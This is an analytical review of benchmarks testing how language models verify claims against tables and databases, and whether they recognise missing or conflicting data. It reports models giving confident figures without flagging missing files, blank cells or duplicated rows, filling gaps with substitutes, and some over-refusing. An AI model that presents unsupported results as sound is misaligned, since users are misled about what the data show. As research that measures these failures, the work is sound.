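The three most accurate models hardly ever gave a not-enough-information (NEI) verdict on claims the database could settle, but they missed between 22% and 33% of the real NEI claims. Qwen3 8B found 94% of the NEI claims but also gave that verdict on more than half of the claims the database could settle. On a test with few NEI claims, most of its NEI verdicts would be wrong.

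Theologitis and colleagues describe this as a difference between proprietary models, which avoid NEI, and open ones, which overuse it. That fits the four models they compare most closely, but not the full results. GPT-4.1-nano is proprietary and overuses NEI more than Qwen3 8B does. Claude 3 Haiku, also proprietary, overuses it to a lesser extent, with an NEI recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.43. The difference seems to depend more on how capable a model is than on whether it is open or proprietary.

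The published scores also allow a rough estimate of how the models labelled the NEI claims they got wrong. GPT-5-mini got about 74 wrong, and the totals for the other labels imply that it called between 45 and 55 of them refuted and the rest supported. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 106 wrong and called between 60 and 70 of them refuted. Both models therefore tended to treat a fact missing from the database as false.

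Some developers of fact-checking systems try to prevent this with an explicit rule. In *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026), one model checks another's verdicts and is instructed that absent data must always lead to "not enough info", never to "refute". But the same prompt allows "refute" for a compound claim whose main part is merely unsupported, so a model following both instructions could still refute a claim because the data are missing.

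### GPT-4o-mini's missing verdicts

GPT-4o-mini's scores account for only about 630 verdicts on 1,000 claims, so its NEI recall of 0.107 may not reflect an extreme tendency to avoid NEI. Dividing the number of correct verdicts for each label by the precision for that label gives the number of times the model used it, which is about 247 for supported, 328 for refuted and 52 for NEI. The same calculation accounts for at least 98% of the claims for each of the other 29 models.

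The most likely explanation is that some runs exceeded the 20-call limit, although Theologitis and colleagues don't report how many runs failed. Badly formatted answers are less likely, because the researchers repeated any run that produced one. In the first version of the paper, they also reported that GPT-4o-mini used 27 million tokens over the test, about twice as many as GPT-5-mini, as would happen if its searches were long and unsuccessful.

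At least 130 of the missing verdicts must belong to NEI claims, because GPT-4o-mini's wrong "supported" and "refuted" verdicts are too few to account for all the NEI claims it missed. The model may have kept looking for data that weren't there. If so, its recall was low more because it failed to stop searching than because it tended to choose the other two verdicts. It was right on about 71% of the claims where it reached a verdict, compared with a published accuracy of 44.5%.

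More searching didn't generally help the other models either. The best ones averaged between four and eight calls per claim, and models that made many more or many fewer did worse. One careless query can return hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Qwen3 8B ran with a context window of about 40,000, a tenth of GPT-5-mini's. Some models didn't query the database at all for many claims, despite being instructed to.

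The strongest models seldom had trouble with SQL itself. GPT-5-mini's queries ran and returned results 93% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's did so 99% of the time. Their failed queries were spread evenly over right and wrong verdicts, so most of their errors must come from asking the wrong question of the data or misreading the answer.

### What the NEI score on ClaimDB combines

A model has to look at the database to recognise that it contains no information on tourists, but it can recognise that "most nurturing" is an opinion from the wording alone. Since two thirds of the NEI test claims are counterfactual or subjective, a model could get most of its NEI score from the wording of the claims.

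Suppose a program spotted every counterfactual and subjective claim by its wording, then labeled those NEI and everything else refuted. It would get 222 NEI claims and 333 refuted claims right, an accuracy of about 55%, without querying the database. Seventeen of the 30 models scored lower than that. No real program would spot every such claim, but the calculation shows how much of the test doesn't depend on the data.

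Theologitis and colleagues ran a closed-book control, in which GPT-5-mini had no access to the database. Its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 36.7%, close to the 33% that guessing would give. This is good evidence that the model hadn't memorised the facts in the databases. It is weaker evidence that the wording of the claims doesn't give away the verdicts, because the researchers told the model to rely on its stored knowledge, not to look for clues in the phrasing. Training a classifier on the claims alone, as Gupta and colleagues did for INFOTABS, would test this better, and ClaimDB's large training set would make that easy.

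ClaimDB doesn't report results separately for the three kinds of NEI claim, so a model's recall on any one kind could fall within a wide range. GPT-5-mini missed about 74 NEI claims. If it missed each kind equally often, it recognised 78% of the outside-the-schema claims. If all 74 were outside-the-schema claims, it recognised only a third of them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which missed about 106 NEI claims, the worst case is 5%. These worst cases are unlikely, but overall NEI recall on ClaimDB can't show how well either model notices that a database lacks the information needed to check a claim.

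ClaimDB also has no outside-the-schema claims designed around missing values, such as a blank cell, a missing year or a city with no row. These gaps are common in real databases, and BIRD deliberately includes blank values. ClaimDB's outside-the-schema claims are all about things the database doesn't represent at all. A model can often catch a missing concept by reading the list of columns, but to catch a missing value it has to query the right column and notice that nothing is there.

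### When a failed search looks like missing data

*Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, January 2026) describes a benchmark that makes the search harder still. It uses 434 tables of national statistics from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, with an average of nearly 600,000 rows per table. A model isn't told which table a claim comes from, so it has to find the right table and then the right rows.

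The claims follow six patterns, such as a country ranking among the top five on some measure, or a value rising for at least eight years in a row. A program searched the tables for facts that fit these patterns, and a large Qwen3 model turned them into sentences in English, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi. The researchers made false claims by changing a number, a rank or a period, or by reversing a trend. The dataset has 78,503 true claims, each linked to the data behind it. People who checked a sample judged about 90% of the English, Chinese and Spanish claims good, but only 66% of the Hindi ones.

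None of the claims is a not-enough-information (NEI) case. Apart from some faulty items, the OECD data are enough to support or refute each one, so an NEI verdict is nearly always an error.

Devasier and colleagues built a baseline system around a smaller Qwen3 model. It splits a claim into simple parts and picks the table whose description is most similar to each part. It then writes an SQL query, with up to three more attempts if the query fails, and uses the result to judge the claim. On the claims that people had checked, the system was right 15.5% of the time. When the researchers gave it the correct table, accuracy rose to 36.0%. Guessing true or false at random would get about half of the claims right, but the system did worse because 53% of its verdicts were "not enough information".

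The researchers then checked how often the system had found the right evidence before giving each verdict.

| Verdict given | Right table found | Right data found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| False | 36.8% | 21.0% |
| NEI | 21.3% | 10.4% |

In about nine out of ten cases where the system answered NEI, it had retrieved the wrong data. The verdict was then wrong for the database as a whole, though often reasonable for the retrieved rows, since these didn't settle the claim. "The evidence" in Qiu and colleagues' definition of NEI could here mean either the few rows that a query returned or the millions that it didn't.

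The "false" verdicts have a similar weakness, since the system reached four out of five of them without the right data. Devasier and colleagues suggest that other data can also contradict a false claim. That must sometimes be true, but a system that retrieves figures for road injuries when the claim is about road deaths will find a mismatch whether the claim is true or false.

Stored knowledge did little to make up for the failed searches. When the researchers hid the number in a claim and asked the Qwen3 model to fill it in, it gave the exact value for 2% of claims and a value within about 25% of the correct one for 15%. When they showed it whole claims without data and allowed only "true" or "false" as answers, it answered "false" to 89% of them and was right about half the time. GPT-5-mini also scored close to chance without ClaimDB's databases, so both benchmarks mostly test what a model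 can find.

### Rewriting the prompt

If models misuse the not-enough-information verdict, better instructions might help. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that automatically improve a prompt by trying new wordings on training examples. The starting instruction told the model only to verify the claim against the table. One of the programs, SIMBA, has the model compare its successful and failed attempts, write rules from them and add those rules to the prompt. SIMBA used 100 training claims and optimized only for accuracy.

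The researchers tested on TabFact, which has two labels, and on three datasets that add a not-enough-information label. All four use tables small enough to read. The table below gives accuracy for Qwen3 32B before and after SIMBA.

| Method | TabFact (two labels) | SciTab | PubHealthTab | MMSci |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 64.1 → 67.6 | 52.9 → 52.7 | 84.4 → 85.6 | 68.2 → 70.6 |
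| Reason step by step | 84.5 → 85.2 | 66.4 → 68.8 | 88.3 → 90.0 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| Use SQL | 86.4 → 86.1 | 61.5 → 66.2 | 87.8 → 90.6 | 87.5 → 85.9 |
| Write Python code | 85.9 → 85.4 | 58.0 → 69.2 | 85.6 → 85.6 | 87.5 → 86.5 |

The largest gains came on SciTab, a set of claims from computer science papers, when the model could use SQL or Python. On the other datasets, the changes were small and sometimes negative. PubHealthTab's test set has only 180 claims, so its gain of 2.8 points with SQL amounts to five claims.

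Du and colleagues also published the verdicts behind the TabFact scores. The models could still answer "not enough information" (NEI), although no TabFact claim has that label. When the model answered directly, the new prompt reduced NEI verdicts from 350 to 276 out of 8,609. Most of the gain came from a much larger shift from "supported" to "refuted". The model's recall rose from 38% to 67% on refuted claims and fell from 90% to 68% on supported ones.

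Some of the new rules discourage NEI. The prompt for step-by-step reasoning includes the rule "Avoid assuming the table lacks certain metrics unless explicitly stated". This is poor advice when NEI is a possible verdict, because tables rarely state what they lack. A model that followed it on the football table would have no reason to answer NEI to a claim about average crowds. Accuracy with this prompt still rose slightly on the three datasets with NEI claims, so the model may not have taken the rule literally. TabFact's counts can't show whether the model lost any correct NEI verdicts, because TabFact has no NEI claims.

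SIMBA also cut the share of SciTab claims on which Qwen3 32B used SQL from 90% to 35%, while accuracy rose. A model can often do better by reading a small table than by querying it. ClaimDB's databases are too large to read, so a model that learned to avoid SQL there would do very badly.

The tool also caused false NEI verdicts. Du and colleagues compared Qwen3 8B's answers on 50 SciTab claims with and without SQL. In five cases the model was right when it reasoned step by step but wrong when it used SQL, and all five involved a tool error. After such errors the model tended to stop and answer either NEI or "refuted", even though the table was in its prompt.

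### "The data lack it" and "I did not find it"

A user needs to know whether the data lack a fact or the model failed to find it. If the fact is missing, the user has to look elsewhere, but if the model missed it, another query may be enough. A search to check claims about Hyampom's schools could end in any of the following ways.

| What happened | What it establishes | What the model should do |
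| --- | --- | --- |
| The schema has nothing on home schooling | The data lack it | Answer NEI |
| Hyampom has a row, but its enrolment is blank | The value is missing | Answer NEI, unless other values decide the claim |
| A query for "Hyampon" returns no rows | Only that the misspelt name isn't there | Correct the name and search again |
| A query fails with an error | Nothing about the data | Fix the query |
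| The model reaches its limit of calls | Nothing about the data | Abstain, and say that the search was incomplete |

ClaimDB has no option to abstain, so a model whose search fails still has to choose one of the three labels. The natural choice is NEI (not enough information), which is scored as correct whenever the claim is NEI. Some of Qwen3 8B's 94% recall on NEI claims may come from failed searches.

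Researchers could find out by making the same check as Devasier and colleagues. Each supported or refuted claim in ClaimDB comes from a BIRD query, which names the tables and columns needed to check it. Comparing these with the model's own queries would separate the cases where Qwen3 8B never queried the right columns from those where it retrieved the right figures and still answered NEI. For outside-the-schema claims, a test could credit NEI only if the model had first looked up the schema and named the missing information.

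## Taking the table away or changing what it says

A log of a model's queries can show that the model retrieved the right data, but not that it used them. When a correct table covers a well-known subject, the model will usually reach the same verdict whether it reads the table or relies on memory, so a high score could come from either. Researchers separate the two by changing the evidence and checking whether the verdict changes with it.

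Take the claim that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, this time with a table of countries and their capitals.

| What the model gets | Verdict from reading | Verdict from recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A table with Lisbon as Portugal's capital | Supported | Supported |
| No table | NEI | Supported |
| The same table with Porto in place of Lisbon | Refuted | Supported |

Testers can also use data newer than the model. Stored knowledge doesn't help with last week's election results, so a model that scores well above guessing must be reading the data.

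Each of these methods has limits. Removing the table shows what a model could have recalled, but not what it does when it has the table. Altering the table makes it conflict with the model's memory, but a wrong answer may come from misreading the table as well as from memory. Newer data need new questions, which may be harder or easier than the old ones.

### GPT-4o-mini without its tables

When Huang and colleagues withheld the StructFact data and told GPT-4o-mini to use its own knowledge, it gave the following verdicts.

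| Gold label | Answered supported | Answered refuted | Answered NEI | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 3,310 | 1,529 | 1,804 | 6,643 |
| Refuted | 1,563 | 2,805 | 2,043 | 6,411 |
| NEI | 117 | 79 | 157 | 353 |
| Total | 4,990 | 4,413 | 4,004 | 13,407 |

The correct verdicts total 6,272 out of 13,407, an accuracy of 46.8%. The same calculation for the ordinary test gives this comparison.

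| Measure | With data | Without data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 65.1% | 46.8% |
| Share of verdicts that are NEI | 9.7% | 29.9% |
| Recall, supported | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Recall, refuted | 73.4% | 43.8% |
| Recall, NEI | 20.1% | 44.5% |
| Share of yes and no answers that are right | 71.5% | 65.0% |

Without any data, the model answered yes or no to 70% of the questions, and 65% of those answers were right. The data helped most with questions whose correct answer was "no". Without the data, the model lost 1,901 correct "no" answers and 644 correct "yes" answers. Many false claims are probably plausible but wrong in one name or number, which a model can't check without the table.

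A coin toss would get about half of the yes-or-no answers right, so luck explains much of the 65%. The model gave the wrong yes-or-no answer to 3,092 of the supported and refuted questions. If those were all guesses, about as many other guesses would have been right. That would leave roughly 3,000 questions, or 23% of the supported and refuted ones, that it got right for some other reason. Stored knowledge is the obvious explanation, but the wording of a question can also give the answer away, as it did in INFOTABS. GPT-5-mini did little better than guessing without ClaimDB's databases, so questions about StructFact's Wikipedia data seem easier to answer without reading the data.

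The gold labels stayed the same in this test, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Without the lab report, the only sensible reply to the question about white blood cell counts is that there isn't enough information to answer, but the gold label is still No. A model that correctly pointed out the missing data every time would be marked wrong on 97% of the questions.

The effect is clearest on arithmetic questions, where GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, below the one-third expected from guessing among the three options. Unless its yes and no answers were right less than half the time, it must have answered NEI on about half of these questions or more, which is reasonable for a model that has no figures to calculate with.

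Recall for NEI questions more than doubled when the table was removed, because the model gave the NEI verdict three times as often. It had not become better at spotting gaps in a table, since it had no table.

### Shuffled tables and newer ones

Huang and colleagues also shuffled the rows and columns of the tables, and the items in the lists. Shuffling doesn't change the facts, so a model that read the data perfectly and a model that ignored the table and answered from memory would both give the same verdicts as before.

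| Task type (accuracy) | Original data | Rows and columns shuffled | No data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic calculation | 63.9% | 54.8% | 25.9% |
| Geography-time reasoning | 59.9% | 56.3% | 49.1% |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 67.6% | 58.9% | 53.3% |
| Composition understanding | 71.9% | 67.2% | 51.7% |
| Structured and unstructured data | 65.9% | 59.3% | 55.4% |

Shuffling lowered accuracy by between 3.6 and 9.2 points. Huang and colleagues call the effect marginal and cite a largest decline of 3.2%, but that figure is for precision. The exact accuracy losses are uncertain because the accuracy and recall they report for this condition differ by one or two points on three of the tasks, although the two should be equal. Shuffling only the rows or only the columns lowered accuracy by between 1 and 4 points.

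The drop is evidence that GPT-4o-mini was using the tables, though imperfectly, because the order of the rows couldn't affect an answer from memory. Truncation may also explain the drop. The researchers limited the evidence to 2,500 tokens, and if they shuffled long tables before cutting them to that length, some of the rows a question needed would have been removed.

Huang and colleagues built StructFact-Unseen to test GPT-4o-mini, whose training data end in October 2023, on new Wikipedia pages dating from December 15, 2024 to January 14, 2025. They describe the overall decline in accuracy as modest but show the results only in a chart. Accuracy held up on arithmetic and on geography and time, but fell considerably on multi-hop questions. They suggest that the model relies more on stored knowledge for these questions.

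The results without data partly agree. The model could answer few arithmetic questions from memory, so losing that help on new tables would barely lower its score, and it could answer more of the multi-hop ones. But it also did fairly well on geography and time without data, and those scores didn't fall on the new pages. The new multi-hop questions may have been harder. A new page can also cover old facts, such as a football season from the 1950s, which the model may already have seen.

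A test like this also goes out of date quickly. Data from January 2025 were new to GPT-4o-mini, but 2026 models have probably trained on them, so Huang and colleagues plan to keep adding new pages.

### Germany, Taiwan and the memorization ratio

The usual way of altering evidence comes from work on text by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In their example, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

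In their notation, an item (*q*, *a*, *c*) consists of a question, an answer and a passage containing that answer. A program replaces every mention of *a* in the passage with a substitute *a*′ and makes *a*′ the correct answer, which gives (*q*, *a*′, *c*′). The substitute can be a name of the same type, a name of a different type, or a more or less famous name. As a control, it can also be another name for the same thing, and then both answers count as correct.

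Longpre and colleagues looked only at questions the model had answered correctly with the original passage. Let *p*ₒ be the share of these on which it keeps the original answer after the change, and *p*ₛ the share on which it gives the substitute. The memorization ratio is

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

If a model keeps the original answer 20% of the time, gives the substitute 50% and something else the remaining 30%, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29. The formula leaves out the "something else" answers because they are errors that don't show the model relying on its memory.

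Those other errors were common. Longpre and colleagues tested versions of T5, a language model from Google, after training them on questions about Wikipedia or news articles. The versions trained on Wikipedia rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases, and gave the original answer in up to 20%. Those trained on news gave the original in up to 75% of cases. The altered passages may have caused some of the errors. When Longpre and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found the expected answer in 82% of the passages with a substitute of the same type, compared with 91% of the original passages.

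Larger versions of T5 relied on memory more than smaller ones. Further training on altered passages nearly eliminated this reliance and improved the model's F1 on unfamiliar kinds of text by 4% to 7%. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) summarizes later findings by other researchers that newer language models tend to keep to their stored knowledge when a prompt contains evidence both for and against it.

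### ContraTable

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, apply the method to a database. Their benchmark, ContraTable, came out in June 2026 and uses real records from football's transfer market. They made a second copy of the database and changed facts that a model is likely to have learned in training, such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship. They swapped names and categories with other valid values and shifted numbers and dates slightly. They left identifiers, transfers and match events unchanged, so the tables still link up.

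Wang and Liu wrote 214 question templates with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and filled in each one from both databases. A program calculates the correct answers. The prompt begins with "Use only the CSV tables below", so ContraTable, unlike StructFact, clearly sets a data-only task. The model has to write an answer and a short explanation instead of choosing a verdict. Because every question has an answer in the tables, ContraTable tests whether a model follows its data but not whether it can recognize insufficient data.

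The questions have three levels. At the lookup level, the answer is in one row of one table. At the join level, the model must link tables, for example to go from a player to the record for the player's country. The temporal level adds steps such as finding a player's latest transfer before a certain date. The table below gives the number of correct answers on the original database and then on the altered one, calculated from the published percentages.

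| Model | Lookup (61 questions) | Joins (79) | Temporal reasoning (74) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 60 → 61 | 75 → 70 | 70 → 66 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 61 → 61 | 75 → 67 | 57 → 43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60 → 59 | 71 → 55 | 49 → 41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59 → 60 | 73 → 57 | 44 → 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54 → 42 | 62 → 28 | 30 → 23 |

GPT-5.4-Mini read every altered cell correctly at the lookup level, so it doesn't routinely replace a table's contents with memorized facts. With 61 questions, its true error rate could still be about 5%. On temporal reasoning, its accuracy fell from 77.0% to 58.1%, or 14 fewer correct answers, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance.

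Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell from 94.6% to 89.2% at that level, but that is only four questions. Even if no question changed in its favour, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight.

Wang and Liu conclude that models follow the table less faithfully as the reasoning gets harder. Joins cause more trouble than lookups for most models, but for seven of the ten models tested, the gap is wider for joins than for temporal reasoning. They point out that weak models already score low on the hardest questions, so their scores can't fall as far. Another possible reason is that temporal questions depend more on transfers and matches, which are the same in both databases.

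Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger model had the smaller overall gap, the opposite of what Longpre and colleagues found with T5. The T5 models had trained on similar questions and answers, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### From a gap to a memory error

Wang and Liu attribute the gap to stored knowledge. They read explanations for answers that had changed and found many that cited real-world facts to justify the answer. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't report how many explanations they read or how many showed this pattern.

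They also have no closed-book test of the same questions, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.4-Mini could have recalled the real answers to the 14 questions it lost. If it couldn't, something other than recall caused those losses. The program also fills in each template separately from each database, so the two versions of a question may name different players or clubs, and one version can be harder than the other.

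OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the responses, and it has learned the same real-world facts as the models it was judging. It was given the correct answer and the supporting rows, but it may still have penalised an explanation for accurately reporting a false capital. Such mistakes would occur only on the altered database and would widen the gap. Wang and Liu checked some of its judgements by hand and revised its instructions, but they don't report a rate of agreement.

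Comparing the wrong answers with the real-world ones would help most, and Wang and Liu plan to do this in future work. One comparison isn't enough for questions that link tables. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of a famous Brazilian player's country, and the altered database lists the player as Norwegian, Norway's capital as Lima and Brazil's capital as Cairo. The model could answer Lima by using both the altered nationality and the altered capital, Oslo by using only the altered nationality, Cairo by using only the altered capital, or Brasília by using neither.

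| Answer | How the model probably got there |
| --- | --- |
| Lima | It read both facts from the tables (correct) |
| Brasília | It recalled both facts |
| Cairo | It recalled the citizenship and read the capital |
| Oslo | It read the citizenship and recalled the capital |

Counting only real-world answers would identify Brasília as coming from memory, but would treat Cairo and Oslo, which also come from memory, as ordinary mistakes. A program that can calculate the correct answer can also calculate Cairo and Oslo. Any other wrong answer would then probably be a misreading.

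A reasonable objection to the whole approach is that if a table gave Porto as the capital of Portugal, most users would want to be told about the error. Wang and Liu reply that a database may differ from public knowledge on purpose, as in a simulation or a what-if analysis, and their prompt makes the rule clear. A model could satisfy both demands by answering Porto and adding that the table seems wrong, if the judge accepts such an answer.

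### MemoReason and invented names

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) test whether a model reasons better over a text document when it already knows the subject. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article with invented names, numbers and dates, but left the sentences otherwise unchanged. Written rules keep each version coherent, for example by making the numbers of dead and injured add up to the total casualties.

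Unlike this design, ContraTable keeps real names and attaches false facts to them, so what the model remembers conflicts with the table. A model has nothing to remember about a fully invented document, so a lower score there means that familiarity had been helping. A lower score on ContraTable may instead mean that familiarity got in the way.

Familiarity did help. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the document, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, by between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Over all questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on both versions, with 95.7% on the real articles and 92.3% on the invented ones. Its error rate was about 1.8 times as high on the invented articles (7.7%, compared with 4.3%). Giving OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B more time to reason didn't close its gap, which was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort.

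Tighidet and colleagues also checked how often a wrong answer about an invented document was the right answer about the real one, the comparison missing from ContraTable. They report rates between 1.0% and 3.2% on reasoning questions and conclude that direct recall isn't the main cause of failure.

These rates can't be simple shares of the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 41 errors on questions that only ask for a stated fact, and its reported rate of 1.0% would be less than half an answer. For a follow-up test, Tighidet and colleagues say they calculate a rate for each question and average over all questions, counting a question without errors as zero. If they did the same here, copied answers could make up a larger share of the errors than the averages suggest. Claude made 325 errors on 300 reasoning questions with ten versions each, so its reported rate of 2.0% could mean anything from 6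 to 60 copied answers, or 2% to 19% of its errors. The upper limit is lower for the other eight models. The researchers' conclusion still holds, but copying may be less rare than the published rates suggest.

Copied answers may be rare when the names are invented, because nothing in the document points to the real facts. Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up test that kept the real names and changed only numbers and dates, which is closer to ContraTable. The reported rates for four models were again low, from 2.0% to 3.2%. By the same calculation, copied answers could make up at most 28% of Claude's errors, and less for the other three models. These results are a reason for caution about ContraTable, where the gap could also include many errors that don't repeat the real-world answer.

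They also replaced increasing shares of the real details with invented ones. Accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of the details were replaced, and in six of seven models it recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points when all of them were. Conflict between real and invented facts may therefore add a little to the difficulty, but most of the loss in accuracy remains when every detail is invented.

It isn't clear how familiarity helps. If it worked through memorized facts, changing the names should hurt performance most on documents full of names that are common in training data. Tighidet and colleagues checked this for one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and found no clear relationship (a correlation of −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero). An invented name such as "Tarvien Molquesp" may just be harder for a model to keep track of. ContraTable largely avoids that problem because most of its altered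 values are real names in the wrong place.

A third of the MemoReason questions ask for something the document doesn't contain, and the correct answer is "Cannot be determined". Answering them correctly takes the same skill as recognising a not-enough-information claim. A model that fills gaps from memory should do worse on these questions with real articles than with invented documents, because it may remember facts about the real subjects. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint of this in their results, but the evidence is weak. On the reasoning questions of this kind, four models did better with the invented documents and five did worse. Only three of the differences were statistically significant, and one of those, a drop of 5.5 points for OLMo-3-7B-Think, went against the prediction.

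## When spreadsheets and patient records lack the answer

Most of the tests so far list "not enough information" among the allowed answers, which hints that the data may be insufficient. People who ask for a column's total or a patient's last blood pressure give no such hint and expect a number. If the data can't provide one, the model has to detect that on its own and refuse or ask for clarification.

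### TrustDABench

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, took spreadsheet and CSV tasks with known answers from two existing benchmarks, AIDABench-QA and DABench, and edited the files to make the tasks unanswerable. They treat an analysis as a chain of *K* steps. At step *k*, *F*ₖ is 1 if the evidence is sufficient and consistent and 0 if it isn't, and *R*ₖ is 1 if the model reasons correctly from it. The model can reach the right answer only if

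*F*₁*R*₁ × *F*₂*R*₂ × … × *F*ₖ*R*ₖ = 1, with the product running over all *K* steps.

If any step lacks sound evidence, the product is zero, however well the model reasons. Seven kinds of edit have this effect. The last column below gives the share of AIDABench-QA responses that contained no valid refusal, calculated from the published breakdown of failures.

| Edit | What changes | Tasks | No valid refusal |
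| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing file | One of several necessary files is gone | 32 | 65% |
| Missing field | A necessary column is gone, or the question asks about one that never existed | 396 | 72% |
| Missing values | Necessary cells are blank | 282 | 78% |
| Missing later evidence | The first steps still work, but a later one lacks its data | 121 | 79% |
| Missing structure | The values remain, but not the sheet names or headings that explain them | 18 | 95% |
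| Duplicate header | Two different columns have the same name | 208 | 98% |
| Conflicting values | The file gives two values for the same fact | 148 | 99% |

Language models did most of the work of building the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the edits, Kimi K3 carried them out and GPT-5.4 checked the results. Ten experts then voted on the candidates, and Shi and colleagues kept a task only if at least 90% of the votes on it were "valid". About 86% of the candidates passed.

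Neither the experts' check nor GPT-5.4's was blind. The experts saw how each task was made. According to the paper, GPT-5.4 worked without the construction record, but the prompt printed for the unanswerable tasks includes the editing plan and the expected answer. Seeing this information makes it easier to approve a doubtful task.

The models could run Python code in a sandbox, and another language model scored each response. A full refusal, which must give the right reason and offer no concrete result, scores 1. A partial refusal, which notes the problem but still gives a guess or a substitute figure, scores 0.5. Anything else, including an empty response, scores 0. The table averages the results from the two source benchmarks.

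| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.5% | 15.4% | 68.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.5% | 6.9% | 81.7% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9% | 9.4% | 81.7% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 7.9% | 83.9% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 7.9% | 86.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.2% | 2.6% | 91.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 4.7% | 90.7% | 7.0% |
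| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7% | 4.6% | 91.6% | 6.0% |

Even GPT-5.5 failed to give a valid refusal on about two thirds of the tasks. When Shi and colleagues warned the models about possible defects, scores rose significantly, especially for the stronger models, but stayed low.

The benchmark also has 1,135 tasks with harmless edits, such as reordered rows or converted units, where the model should still find the original answer. Claude Sonnet 5 handled these best, although it was not the best at refusing. It failed on 9.1% of the edited versions of tasks it had solved before, against 13.2% for GPT-5.5.

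### A conflict in the table of clubs

Suppose someone asks for the combined capacity of the stadiums in Lisbon, Leeds and Cardiff. In the earlier football table, the answer is 31,000 + 18,500 + 24,000 = 73,500. An editor then adds a second row for Northgate Town, with the same city and founding year but a capacity of 21,500.

| Response | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Northgate Town has two capacities, 18,500 and 21,500. Which one should count? | 1 |
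| Northgate Town has two capacities. Using the first, the total is 73,500. | 0.5 |
| The total is 95,000. | 0 |

A program that adds up the rows for the three cities gets 95,000, which counts Leeds twice. Claude Sonnet 5 made this mistake in a real test case, a ledger of kitchen range hoods. Two rows for the same hood model and barcode range listed quantities of 43 and 25, so the correct total was either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which row was right. Claude added both quantities and reported 1,176.

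The edit has to affect the answer. If the user asked which of the three cities has the largest stadium, the answer would still be Lisbon, and refusing to answer would be wrong. The editing model therefore had to confirm that the two values lead to different answers and that nothing else in the files shows which value is right.

When one row supports the claim that Northgate Town's stadium holds more than 20,000 people and another refutes it, the table doesn't settle the claim, so this case also fits the definition of "not enough information". None of the five constructions that Qiu and colleagues compared produces such conflicts, because the evidence in all of them is absent, irrelevant or incomplete. A model could therefore do well on all five without being tested on a table that contradicts itself.

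A response that gave both possible totals, 73,500 and 76,500, and explained why there are two would apparently earn only half a point under the scoring rule, because it contains concrete results. Many users would prefer that response to one that only asked a question.

### Why models miss conflicts more often than gaps

Together, the eight models scored 16.49% on the five edits that remove something and 0.46% on the two that create a conflict, or about 13 of 2,848 possible points. No model scored above 1.54% on conflicts, so GPT-5.5 must have earned nearly all its points on the other edits, where its score works out to about 34%.

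Shi and colleagues attribute this to "path-following bias". Once a model finds a calculation that runs, it carries on without checking whether the data justify the calculation. In about three quarters of the failures on AIDABench-QA, the model gave its answer without mentioning any problem.

The software probably contributes. Code that asks for a missing file or column stops with an error, so the model has to react. Blank cells are easier to overlook because pandas, the Python library these models typically use for tables, skips them when it calculates an average. With conflicting values, the code runs normally and returns a plausible number. The order of the edits in the first table roughly follows how clearly the software signals each problem.

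A model can find that data are missing just by looking for what it needs, but to find that data conflict, it has to keep looking after it has found what it needs, without any instruction in the task to do so.

Pandas can hide the problem when two columns share a name, because it adds ".1" to the second. One workbook had two columns headed "Total Score". GPT-5.5 compared them and found that they differed in 399 rows. It then used the column without the suffix, on the grounds that its name matched the question exactly, and reported that 58.48% of staff were high performers. The other column gives 69.79%. Both columns had the same name in the file, so the suffix was no reason to prefer either.

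Models also fill gaps they have noticed. In one task, the user asked how many people appeared on two lists, but one of the files was missing. Qwen3.6 27B correctly identified the missing file and then answered "0". In another, GPT-5.5 needed to know which month each staff record described, but the edit had removed the monthly sheet names. It grouped people by the month they were hired instead, which answers a different question.

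Shi and colleagues attribute 27.1% of failures on AIDABench-QA to not matching the question to the right column, the largest share of any cause. This share is the largest mainly because missing fields are the most common edit. Per task, the models handled missing fields better than every other edit except missing files.

### Models that refuse too much

TrustDABench gives credit for a refusal only if the stated reason matches the actual flaw, so a model can't get full marks just by refusing every task. In an earlier benchmark, some models refused so often that they looked more careful than they were.

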